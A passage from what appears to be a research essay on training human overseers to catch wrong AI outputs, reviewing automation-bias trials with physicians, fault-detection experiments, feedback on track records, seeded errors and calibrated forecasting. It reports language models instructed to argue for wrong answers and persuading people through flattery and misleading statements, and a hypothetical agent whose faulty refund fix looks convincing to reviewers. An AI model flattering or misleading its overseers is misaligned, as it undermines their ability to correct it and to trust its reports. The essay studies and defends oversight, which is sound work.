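The physicians had good reason to take the citations seriously. The AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most of them thought a citation supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the rest. The table may exaggerate the effect of citations, because Chanda and colleagues did not vary them at random. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to think its citations supported it.

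Accurate but incomplete answers are a serious problem for expert overseers. A lawyer who finds that an AI has quoted a contract exactly may trust its answer more, even if a later amendment cancels the clause. A warning about flattery would not help this lawyer, who needs to know which later pages to check.

### Physicians trained to use AI

Twenty hours of training did not stop physicians from following bad AI advice in a 2025 trial in Pakistan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who had all taken a course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate outputs critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half were offered the model's unaltered suggestions, and the other half were offered suggestions in which the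 researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the participants' reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with sound suggestions and 73.3% with the partly flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with an interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The participants' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound suggestions and 76.1% with the partly flawed set.

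Only three of the six cases in the flawed set contained errors, so the damage in those cases was probably about twice the average. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, physicians still chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors. Some may never have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

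Every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that the training was not enough, but not whether it helped. Without it, physicians might have lost 28 points instead of 14, which would mean the course halved the damage, or they might have lost the same 14, which would mean it did nothing. The course was also a general one on AI, so the trial did not test inoculation.

The 14-point difference also includes the benefit of correct suggestions, because the comparison group received three more of them. That benefit can be large. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial of 58 trained physicians in Pakistan, those with access to a language model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%.

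In that trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The model may have written fuller answers, but the physicians probably also turned down some good advice. Training that only made such experts more suspicious could do more harm than good.

Physicians may find bad advice harder to resist in real hospitals than in the 2025 trial. The trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, mentions fatigue during long shifts and a preference for efficiency over thoroughness. The trial also allowed an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, more than many real appointments allow.

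*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) found a related difficulty among 185 second-year medical students, who attended a lecture on AI's limitations and then diagnosed a case, first alone and then with a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups reported being influenced by the AI more than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether it had made them more accurate. Here too, everyone had attended the lecture, so nobody knows how the students would have done without it.

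### Showing which suggestions are doubtful

In a follow-up to the 2025 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 72 AI-trained physicians work on six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the suggestions. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The researchers produced each rating by averaging ratings from three language models from different families.

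Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. General suspicion probably doesn't explain the gain, because half of the suggestions were sound and rejecting them would have lowered the scores. The result is therefore more relevant to overseers than most of the experiments on warnings, which measured only resistance.

The trial tested the overall accuracy figure and the traffic light together. The traffic light probably had the larger effect, since one overall figure doesn't show which suggestions are good and which are bad. Physicians have not done well when asked to tell them apart unaided. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (2024), physicians who had to judge whether an AI's suggestions were right were no more accurate than physicians who did not, and they overestimated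 the AI's accuracy by about 30%.

The traffic light is closer to a second opinion than to inoculation, because the three models did some of the checking. It may work less well outside the trial. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in ChatGPT's suggestions, and other models had a fair chance of spotting them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the other models may make the same one, and the light would then be green. A company that used three similar models to check its coding agent would have the same problem.

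### Letting people experience a failure

The nearest precedent for inoculating overseers is a series of experiments in Berlin in which people saw a machine fail during training. Participants ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated assistant raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check its diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs.

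Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, told 24 engineering students that the assistant could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the assistant also failed to report two of the ten faults in a training session, and the researchers gave them feedback on how well they had detected the faults. The study roughly compares forewarning alone with forewarning plus a small, harmless dose of the real problem.

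In the test that followed, the assistant missed two faults and, at the end, misdiagnosed another. The table shows how many students made each mistake:

| Mistake | Warned only | Warned, and had experienced missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the assistant missed | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

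The warning alone did very little. Students who received only the warning improved sharply after the assistant failed once during the test, so they seem to have learned from that failure what they had not learned from the warning. Each group had about a dozen people, so one person makes a difference of eight or nine percentage points, but the gap at the first missed fault is far too large for that to explain it.

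The protection covered only the kind of failure the students had experienced. They watched more closely for faults the assistant missed but checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others did. In a 2006 experiment cited by Bahner and colleagues, wrong diagnoses during training made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch for faults the assistant missed.

Cross-protection therefore failed between two functions of the same machine. An overseer who once overlooked an agent's missing refund test may learn to look for missing tests but still accept the agent's wrong explanation of a bug. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function, which is feasible for an assistant with two functions but much harder for a chatbot that can write code, summarise contracts and answer medical questions.

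Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, ran a larger experiment on people's ability to reject wrong diagnoses. They again warned all 88 participants, who were engineering students, to cross-check the assistant. For half of them, the assistant's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 2 of those 44 students accepted it, compared with 9 of the other 44.

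The assistant gave some students 5 correct diagnoses between its two wrong ones, and gave others 20. No student accepted the second wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 2 of 22 did after 20. The protection might have been fading, but two people are too few to tell.

Eleven students accepted the final wrong diagnosis. Five of them had looked at all the information they needed to recognize the error, but four of those five seem not to have taken it in. Code reviewers can do the same by opening every changed file, scrolling to the end and approving. An employer who measured only whether overseers had carried out their checks would miss this.

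Like inoculation, the Berlin training exposed people to a weakened version of the problem in advance. But the assistant did not argue for its diagnoses, and people learned from ground-truth feedback when they saw it fail. Unlike McGuire's experiments, the Berlin training supports Komissarov's claim that being fooled teaches people something that instruction does not.

The Berlin participants were also beginners who had practised for a few hours. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. The Berlin results are compatible with this, since experiencing a failure reduced some errors without eliminating them. It is unclear whether one planted failure would much affect a senior engineer who has approved an agent's work for a year without trouble.

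### Testing inoculation on experts

None of the experiments described here randomly assigned people with different levels of expertise to be inoculated or not. The medical studies compared levels of experience without inoculating anyone, and the Berlin experiments trained only beginners. Experienced doctors also differ from students in more than knowledge. They are older, for example, and may differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking (their "need for cognition"), which may also predict resistance to persuasion.

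The closest result comes from Guo and colleagues, whose briefing seemed to help only on unfamiliar topics. But familiarity with the news is very different from expertise in a billing program.

There is even less evidence about expertise in persuasion. The champion debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiment took part as persuaders, so their results do not show how well they would resist an AI. They might see through its arguments quickly, or accept an argument because they admire how well it is made.

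A proper test would include developers who know the billing program well and some who are new to it. A random half of each group would take an inoculation course, and then everyone would review the same mix of sound and faulty changes. If only the newcomers got better at telling sound changes from faulty ones, the company could skip the course for its senior developers. If the course helped only the senior developers, that would suggest people need to know the program before they can use the lesson, and newcomers would be better off learning how refunds work.

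Such a test would need many participants, because detecting a difference between two groups' gains takes about four times as many people as detecting an average gain of the same size. Qazi and colleagues needed 72 physicians to detect an average gain of 7.6 points, so a similar trial would need nearly 300 to detect that senior physicians had gained 7.6 points more than junior ones.

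## What feedback on correctness adds

The engineering students in Berlin learned from ground-truth feedback to watch for missed faults, although nobody had taught them about persuasive tactics. An overseer who gets such feedback learns how often a particular agent, or a particular kind of output, is right, without needing to know why the bad outputs looked convincing.

A list of persuasive tactics gives an overseer little help with a true statement such as "All twelve tests pass." But an overseer who has learned that three earlier changes described this way broke refunds will probably test refunds on the fourth.

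### What a track record can teach

How much an overseer learns from an agent's record depends on how finely the record is divided. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example, who checks 2,000 outputs of which 100 are wrong, learns only that the agent is wrong 5% of the time. This helps the reviewer decide how cautious to be overall, and so where to set the cut-off for rejection. It doesn't help the reviewer tell wrong outputs from correct ones, because the 5% applies equally to every output.

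Suppose that 200 of the outputs change refund code, and that these include 50 of the 100 wrong ones. A quarter of the refund changes are then wrong, compared with fewer than 3% of the rest. A rule that rejected every refund change would have a d′ of about 1.41, compared with 0.32 for flattery in the earlier example. (The rates in both examples are invented.) The reviewer wouldn't reject all 200 refund changes, but would know to spend the afternoon checking them.

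People can learn this kind of pattern from feedback even when it runs against common sense. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's guess about which colour had the most dots and how confident the AI was. They judged whether the guess was right and immediately found out whether it was. They got better at this when the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. A general course could not have taught them that last pattern, since higher confidence usually means higher accuracy. However, participants saw a confidence score on every trial, which is more help than a code reviewer gets.

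### Five conversations with the same assistant

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn how reliable an assistant is when it can argue for its answers. In each of four experiments, people first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how sure they were. They got about half right. Most then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned.

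The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. It argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often people came round to its answer:

| Experiment | Feedback after each answer? | Assistant had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
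| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (conversations only, 106 students) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (conversations only, 97 students) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

The rates are lower in Experiment 3 because people were harder to sway on the last question. In the first two experiments, that question was one they had been unsure about, and the assistant was right about half the time. In the third, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant was always wrong.

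Without feedback, the track record made no detectable difference (48% versus 38%, a gap well within chance). With feedback, people followed the assistant with the good record far more often, and Experiment 3 assigned feedback at random, so the comparison is fair. The instructions had also told people that the advisor might be wrong and that they should think critically, but this evidently did not have the same effect as feedback.

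People without feedback did notice some errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, an assistant that disagreed with them persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But they kept trusting it. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. An overseer who simply corrects an agent's error may likewise keep trusting the agent.

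Learning was incomplete even with feedback. On a two-choice question, an advisor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can pick the other answer. Yet in Experiment 1, people who had just seen the assistant fail four times in a row still took its answer 61% of the time, when random switching would have produced about 40%. The same people said they would be unlikely to follow its advice in real life (2.5 on a seven-point scale). *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways feedback on an AI can fail: people's stated beliefs don't change, they change too little, or they change while behaviour stays the same; these results fit the third.

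The most worrying figure in the table for overseers is the 67% of people who gave up a right answer they had been about 95% sure of, after feedback had correctly taught them that the assistant was reliable. Among people who talked to an equally reliable assistant without feedback, 38% did so. Jones and colleagues don't test that comparison separately, but with around 50 people in each group, a 29-point gap is unlikely to be chance.

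The billing agent is in the same position as that assistant. Its first thirty fixes were sound, so trusting it is sensible on average. But the company employs an overseer to catch a bad thirty-first fix, and feedback showing only that the agent is usually right could make that harder.

### Confidence, hints and human advisors

In every experiment, the surer people were of their first answer, the harder they were to persuade. The assistant was about as persuasive when wrong as when right among people who were 50% sure, but about 17 percentage points more persuasive when right among those who were 90% sure. This difference arose almost entirely because people who were 90% sure of a correct answer tended to keep it.

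Confidence was a poor guide to correctness. Of the answers given with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. The researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong, so an experienced reviewer would probably do better on familiar code.

Half the groups in Experiment 3 saw a single line from the assistant stating which answer was correct, instead of having a conversation. These hints were much less persuasive than conversations (17% against 42%), but feedback had much the same effect on how people used them. With feedback, 25% followed the hint from an assistant with a perfect record and 6% followed one from an assistant that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

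A one-line hint contains no flattery and no argument, so people must have been learning from the results alone. This is the best evidence that feedback can work without any insight into persuasion. (The effect of the track record was not significantly smaller for hints on the main measure, though it was on a secondary measure of confidence.)

Experiment 4 replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 and gave some of its 263 participants a human advisor instead. Everyone received feedback. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that was not significant. Jones and colleagues suspect that the human advisors explained even correct answers badly and so earned little credit for them. For example, one advisor arguing for a true claim said that Mount Everest is less than a mile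 tall.

GPT-5 was also more persuasive before it had a track record. It persuaded people in 83% of first disagreements, compared with 50% for human advisors. Trust in the AI started high, and feedback mostly lowered it. A new overseer therefore needs feedback in the first week, before approving a few hundred changes on trust.

### Flattery and the liking for hard thinking

The researchers also used a language model to label all 3,563 conversations, looking for features that went with successful persuasion. When they considered the features together, only flattery and misleading statements predicted success, multiplying the odds by about 1.8 and 1.6 respectively. Flattery in the assistant's first message multiplied the odds by 2.5.

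This may not justify teaching people to spot flattery, because nobody varied flattery at random and its use changed sharply between models. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%, yet GPT-5 still persuaded people easily. When GPT-5 argued for a wrong answer, it made misleading statements more often than GPT-4.5 did (84% against 66%), and even the researchers found it hard to agree on which statements were misleading. A course built around GPT-4.5's flattery would have been largely out of date by the fourth experiment.

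In the first three experiments, people who scored one standard deviation higher on need for cognition were persuaded about four percentage points less often. Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability made no difference, but only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about senior engineers.

### Feedback added to Bad News

Jones and colleagues did not inoculate their participants. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, combined inoculation with feedback. In their first experiment, 191 people played Bad News and then rated twelve posts, nine fake and three true. After each rating, half of the players received feedback on whether the post was real and which of the game's techniques it used.

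A week later, everyone rated the posts they had first seen before the game. The gap between their ratings of true and fake posts had grown by 0.73 points on the seven-point scale with feedback, compared with 0.06 with the game alone. Belief in the true posts barely moved in the feedback group, so people had not just become suspicious of everything.

The second experiment, with 312 people in Britain, tried to find out which part of the feedback had helped. The table gives average ratings before the game and a week after it, together with the time people spent on the exercise. The figures come from the paper's supplement, *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment for Gamified Misinformation Interventions*:

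| Exercise after the game | Minutes | Fake posts | True posts | Growth in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating posts, no feedback | 1.7 | 3.11 to 2.73 | 5.78 to 5.62 | 0.22 |
| Right or wrong | 2.6 | 3.11 to 2.43 | 5.72 to 5.60 | 0.56 |
| Right or wrong, plus the ideal rating (1 or 7) | 2.4 | 3.27 to 2.27 | 5.64 to 5.48 | 0.84 |
| Right or wrong, plus the technique | 5.5 | 3.28 to 2.67 | 5.78 to 5.84 | 0.67 |

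Leder and colleagues expected feedback to work better when it included information about techniques. Feedback with this information took twice as long and was little or no more effective. In their statistical model, plain feedback lowered belief in fake posts significantly more than feedback with techniques did. They suggest that people focused on guessing the technique and paid less attention to whether the post was reliable. The group that saw ideal ratings did best, but some of its members may only have learned to use the ends of the scale.

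All of these people had already played a game about the six techniques, so the result suggests that once people know the techniques, finding out whether they were right helps more than another reminder. It does not show that knowing the techniques is useless.

Leder and colleagues then built short feedback exercises into the public versions of Bad News and Harmony Square, a similar game in which players disrupt a peaceful town's election. They measured discernment by the area under the curve and calculated response bias separately. These are the changes from before the game to after it, in standard deviations:

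| Game and number of players | Discernment | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony Square, no feedback (257) | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Harmony Square, feedback (302) | +0.39 | −0.26 |
| Bad News, no feedback (960) | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.35 |
| Bad News, feedback (930) | +0.06 | +0.16 |
| Bad News, feedback, a validated set of headlines (419) | +0.06 (not significant) | 0.00 |
| Bad News, feedback, Harmony Square's headlines (882) | +0.19 | −0.10 |

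Feedback reduced the extra suspicion in both games where a comparison is possible. The gains in discernment vary a lot: the 0.06 for Bad News is tiny, while the 0.39 for Harmony Square is large for this field. Among the Bad News experiments that Seabrooke and colleagues list, only the Indian one shows a gain above 0.20, and they cast doubt on that result.

Even the larger figure calls for caution. The versions with and without feedback ran in different weeks, so their players may have differed. In the Harmony Square exercise, players who doubted a true headline also read that "sometimes a headline is just a headline", which is advice to be less sceptical as well as feedback. The practice headlines may also have been similar to the test headlines. One of the two true practice headlines was about a president approving a funding package, and the true headline in which belief rose most afterwards,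 by 1.22 points, was about President Biden arguing for childcare and free university. Without feedback, belief in that headline hardly changed.

### Learning from labelled examples alone

None of Leder's groups received feedback without playing a game. Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023) had already tested this in *Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment* and found no benefit. They randomly assigned 282 Americans to four groups. One group practised on 42 headlines, half of them true, and learned after each answer whether it was correct. The second did the same practice with badges, brighter colours and a progress bar. The third played Bad News, and the fourth had no training.

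Everyone then rated 36 new headlines. The area under the curve was 0.81 after practice with badges and 0.79 after plain practice, after Bad News and with no training. The data favoured no difference between the groups by about 38 to one. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues give no figure for response bias, but average ratings did not differ significantly between the groups for either true or fake headlines, so there is no sign of a large shift in suspicion.

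Participants got worse at telling true headlines from fake ones during the practice. The share of true headlines they accepted minus the share of fake headlines they accepted fell from 0.60 in the first third to 0.51 in the last. They may have been tired, or the last headlines may have been harder, because everyone saw the three batches in the same order.

The practice may also have failed to carry over because the practice headlines showed their source and the test headlines did not. Someone who had learned which outlets to trust could not use that knowledge in the test.

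Feedback seems to help when people encounter the same source or techniques again. Jones's participants met the same assistant five times and learned about that assistant. Leder's lab participants practised and were tested on posts built around the same six techniques. The headlines in the 2023 experiment, by contrast, came from many places and had little in common except being true or false. In code review, the same agent changes the same billing program every day, so overseers have a better chance of learning from feedback than newspaper readers do.

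### Who knows the right answer?

Jones's participants learned the correct answer within moments, because the researchers had chosen questions that have one. Jones and colleagues point out that real feedback is often late, as with financial or dietary advice. It may also be confounded, because a job application can fail for many reasons, and some historical or personal questions never get any feedback. An overseer who approves a summary of a contract may not learn of an error in it for years, and then only if the parties dispute the clause it misstated.

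A worse problem than delay is that feedback is plentiful on the outputs that need it least. Companies most need overseers' judgement where answers are hard to check. If a test already covered every kind of refund, the company could run the test, and the reviewer's opinion about refunds would hardly matter.

The feedback that does arrive is also more likely to reveal wrong approvals than wrong rejections. A customer may eventually complain about a faulty change that an overseer approved, but a sound change that was rejected never runs, so nobody finds out that it would have worked. The reviewer in the earlier example wrongly approves 40 outputs and wrongly rejects 190. Ordinary experience could reveal the 40 but almost none of the 190, so the reviewer would learn to reject more. Participants in the experiments, by contrast, learned about both kinds of mistake.

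A company could ask a second reviewer to supply the answers, which works if that reviewer has more time or better tools. A colleague who reads the same tidy description in the same ten minutes may also be misled, and would then teach the first reviewer to approve.

### Seeded errors

One partial remedy is to plant errors. A trainer takes a correct change to the billing program, breaks the refund calculation and puts the change in the reviewer's queue. After the reviewer's verdict, the trainer reveals the error and withdraws the change before it reaches customers. The trainer should also give feedback on some changes that a thorough check has shown to be correct, or the reviewer will learn only to reject.

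When trainers plant faults in changes, they know which changes contain them, even if faults of that kind would normally take months to surface. Planting faults also speeds up learning. If an agent is wrong one time in twenty, a reviewer who learns the outcome of twenty changes has a 36% chance of seeing no mistakes. If a quarter of the changes contain a planted fault, that chance falls below 1%.

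There is no direct evidence yet that planted errors would train reviewers of AI work. The medical trials used them to test physicians, and the Berlin experiments came closest to using them as training. In Berlin, the protection covered only the kind of failure people had experienced. This is a serious limitation because a trainer can plant only errors that somebody has thought of.

A planted error may also be easier to find than a real one. In the original billing fix, the agent missed refunds in both the code and the tests, so everything it wrote was consistent. If a trainer breaks a sound change, the tests that came with it may well cover refunds and fail at once. The trainer would have to delete those tests and rewrite the description, and reviewers might learn to spot signs of that editing.

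Jones's transcripts contain a similar problem. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 conceded in 8% of conversations when instructed to argue for wrong answers, but only once in 1,467 conversations when arguing for right ones. When arguing for wrong answers, they also used mathematics less and more often began by granting the other person's point. An overseer who practised on such transcripts might learn to recognise the patterns of a model told to be wrong. A model that makes an unintended error may show none of these patterns, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that AI might be more persuasive in that case.

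Planting faults in the agent's work can give reviewers practice in finding them, but it also distorts the agent's track record. A reviewer who sees a fault in every fourth change will come to expect that rate, even though the agent's own rate is one in twenty, and would then reject more good work after the exercise ended. The company should therefore keep planted faults out of the agent's record and tell reviewers its real error rate.

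### Outcomes that arrive late

Using real mistakes that were discovered later avoids most of these problems. A company could keep every change its agents proposed, wait six months and use the ones whose outcome is known by then. New overseers would see the faulty refund fix with the agent's description and twelve tests, just as the first reviewer saw them. They could judge a year's worth of changes in a week and learn the outcome of each within seconds.

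Such an archive contains only the errors somebody noticed. An unnoticed error that still overcharges customers would be recorded as a correct change, teaching people to approve it. The archive also describes last year's agent. Rejected changes never ran, so the company would have to pay someone to test a random sample of them. Testing a random sample of approved changes would also help to find unnoticed errors. At an error rate of one in twenty, a thorough check of 100 changes would find about five faults, enough to start a record but too few to divide by type of change.

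When the fault appears six months later, the original reviewer may not remember approving the change, let alone why. A short note written at the time of the verdict, such as "approved because the tests pass and the rounding looks right", would let the reviewer see which reason failed.

A single late correction may still change little, judging by the 61% in Jones's first experiment. *The Belief Update Gate* recommends testing cumulative summaries when separate pieces of feedback don't shift people's beliefs. For the billing program, the review form could show that 10 of this agent's last 40 refund changes were wrong. When beliefs shift but behaviour doesn't, the paper suggests linking the belief more clearly to the decision, so the form might include a button beside that figure to run a refund test.

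## Training in calibrated forecasting compared with inoculation

A review form can show that an agent's refund changes are often wrong, but the overseer still has to weigh that record against a tidy description and twelve passing tests. Training in calibrated forecasting teaches people to do this with probabilities, though it does not cover persuasive tactics. When psychologists tested it, less than an hour of training improved forecasts for months, a better record than inoculation has. However, the forecasters were predicting political events such as military conflicts and changes of leader, and no AI was trying to talk them into a wrong answer.

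### From an error rate to a verdict

Suppose the billing agent got 90 of its last 100 changes right. An overseer trained in forecasting starts from 90% before reading the agent's description, then adjusts for the specific case. If the new change affects refunds, and only 12 of the agent's last 20 refund changes were right, 60% is a better starting point than 90%. Forecasters call a group of similar cases like this a reference class.

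The overseer then examines the change, perhaps runs a refund test, and writes down a probability that the change is correct. Once the outcome is known, the overseer gets a score for that probability.

The overseer can also use the probability to decide whether to check further. Suppose a thorough test takes 10 minutes and always finds a fault, while a fault that reaches customers takes 300 minutes to fix. Testing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above about 3.3% (10/300). A change that the overseer considers 91% likely to be correct still needs a test, however good its description is.

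### The Brier score, calibration and resolution

The usual score for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a correct output counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. An overseer who gives an output a 90% chance of being correct scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Overseers get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe rather than exaggerating.

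A good score requires both calibration and resolution. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes, so that about 80% of the outputs an overseer rates at 80% turn out to be right. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate outputs that are likely to be right from those that are not. If *o* is the overall share of correct outputs, then:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + *o*(1 − *o*)

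The outputs are grouped by the probability the overseer gave them. The calibration error is the squared gap between that probability and the share of the group that was right, averaged across all outputs. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and *o*. The last term depends only on the agent's work, so the overseer cannot change it.

Here are three ways to forecast the same 100 outputs, of which 90 are right. The last column uses the costs from the testing example:

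| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Minutes of testing and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% for every output | 0.0081 | 0 | 0.098 | 3,000 |
| 90% for every output | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 1,000 |
| 97.5% for 80 outputs (78 right), 60% for 20 (12 right) | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 | 800 |

Suppose ten of 100 outputs are faulty. An overseer who gives every output a 90% chance of being correct is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts show only that testing is worthwhile, not which outputs are faulty. That overseer would test all 100, whereas one who says 99% every time would test none and let all ten faults through. An overseer who can separate doubtful outputs from the rest would test only the 20 doubtful ones, finding eight faults and missing two.

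Resolution is therefore closer to discernment, and calibration is closer to response bias, though the measures are not identical. If the overseer who sorts the outputs rejected the 20 doubtful ones, their d′ would be about 1.95. The other two overseers would have a d′ of zero.

A good Brier score does not by itself show that an overseer is skilled. If an agent is right 99% of the time, an overseer who always puts the chance that it is right at 99% would score about 0.01 without reading any of its outputs. An employer should therefore compare overseers' scores only when they have judged the same outputs.

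### How much a convincing argument should count

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why this method might resist persuasion. If an agent is right 90% of the time, the odds that its next output is correct are 9 to 1. Suppose its arguments convince the overseer 95% of the time when it is right and 85% of the time when it is wrong. Being convinced should multiply the odds by 95/85, or about 1.12. This raises the odds to about 10 to 1, and the probability from 90% to only about 91%.

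The same rates make an unconvincing argument more informative. It multiplies the odds by 5/15, which lowers the probability from 90% to 75%.

A test can provide much stronger evidence than an argument. Suppose sound changes pass a refund test 98% of the time and faulty ones pass it 20% of the time. A pass would then raise the probability that a change is sound from 90% to about 98%.

The 95% and 85% are invented, but measured rates give a similar result. Jones and colleagues pooled the first conversations from all four of their experiments and the last conversations from three of them. When people initially disagreed with the language model, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 71% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, a convincing argument would again raise the estimate from 90% to about 91%, and an unconvincing one would lower it to about 86%.

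An overseer who reasons this way needs to know only that wrong outputs are often convincing too, and does not have to find the flaw in an argument or recognise a tactic. The method therefore works as well against selectively presented facts as against flattery.

Calibrated forecasting requires overseers to know how often wrong outputs convince them, which nobody can work out by introspection. An employer would need to record each overseer's verdicts on outputs with known answers, because the rates will differ from person to person. An expert who is convinced by only 40% of wrong arguments could reasonably go from 90% to about 96% confidence that an output is correct after finding its argument convincing.

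Overseers also need to avoid counting the same evidence several times. When the Boston consultants questioned GPT-4, it responded with more statistics and arguments. If these all support the same mistaken idea, the fifth convincing message adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence on forecasting training comes from a tournament that began in 2011, sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency. Five university-based teams competed to predict world events. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to different kinds of training. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports results for the first two years, which covered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office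 before 2012.

The probability training was an interactive course of about 45 minutes. It taught people to look for reference classes, average estimates from sources such as polls and expert panels, and extrapolate trends. It also warned them about overconfidence, confirmation bias and neglecting base rates (how common an outcome is in general). In the first year, another group was trained to imagine a wider range of possible futures, but this training helped less.

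The table gives Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of questions that stayed open for at least a month. The project used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so for questions with two possible outcomes the figures are double those in the earlier example:

| | Alone, no training | Alone, probability training | In a team, no training | In a team, probability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
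| First year | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Second year | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Trained forecasters did better overall in both years. When the researchers analyzed the stages of a question separately, the second-year difference was significant only in the middle weeks. Working in a team helped more than training did, which suggests that overseers might also benefit from comparing notes.

Training improved both calibration and resolution, though the statistical evidence is much stronger for resolution. This is encouraging for review work because overseers need resolution to find errors.

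*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers four years of the project. Training that took no more than an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. If the overseer with two piles of outputs improved their score by 10% through better sorting alone, the doubtful pile of 20 would contain about nine of the ten errors instead of eight.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of the taught principles they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparison with similar cases were more accurate than those that used none of the principles. The researchers did not assign the principles at random, so the better forecasters may have preferred this one. Even so, comparison with similar cases is the part of the course most like starting from an agent's error rate.

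These results do not show that the effects of one hour of training last four years, because the project revised the course every year and gave it at the start of each forecasting season, which lasted eight to ten months. In at least the first two years, forecasters could also reread the material whenever they liked.

Forecasters also saw their own Brier scores, whether or not they had taken the course, so the gains from training were in addition to any gains from seeing the scores. Scores and practice alone may not help much, since people who had taken part in earlier years were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. An employer who started scoring overseers without training them might see little improvement.

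The volunteers were also unusual. In the first two years, all of them had a degree, most were men, and they had completed about two hours of tests to take part. They could spend days researching a question and change their forecasts, while a code reviewer may have ten minutes for a review.

Starting from base rates also leads to bad scores when something rare happens. Forecasters were asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as yes. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. An overseer who trusts a good agent's record will likewise score badly when the agent makes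 a rare mistake, so an employer should not judge the training by one such case.

### AI persuasion on forecasting questions

Nobody in the tournament faced a persuasive AI. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on AI persuasion that included forecasting questions but no training in forecasting. Its 1,242 American participants included quiz takers, who could earn a bonus for accuracy, and persuaders, who could earn one for persuading people. Each quiz had ten two-choice questions. Some were trivia, some paired the right answer with an invented alternative, and some were about events two weeks ahead, such as whether the S&P 500 share index would be higher.

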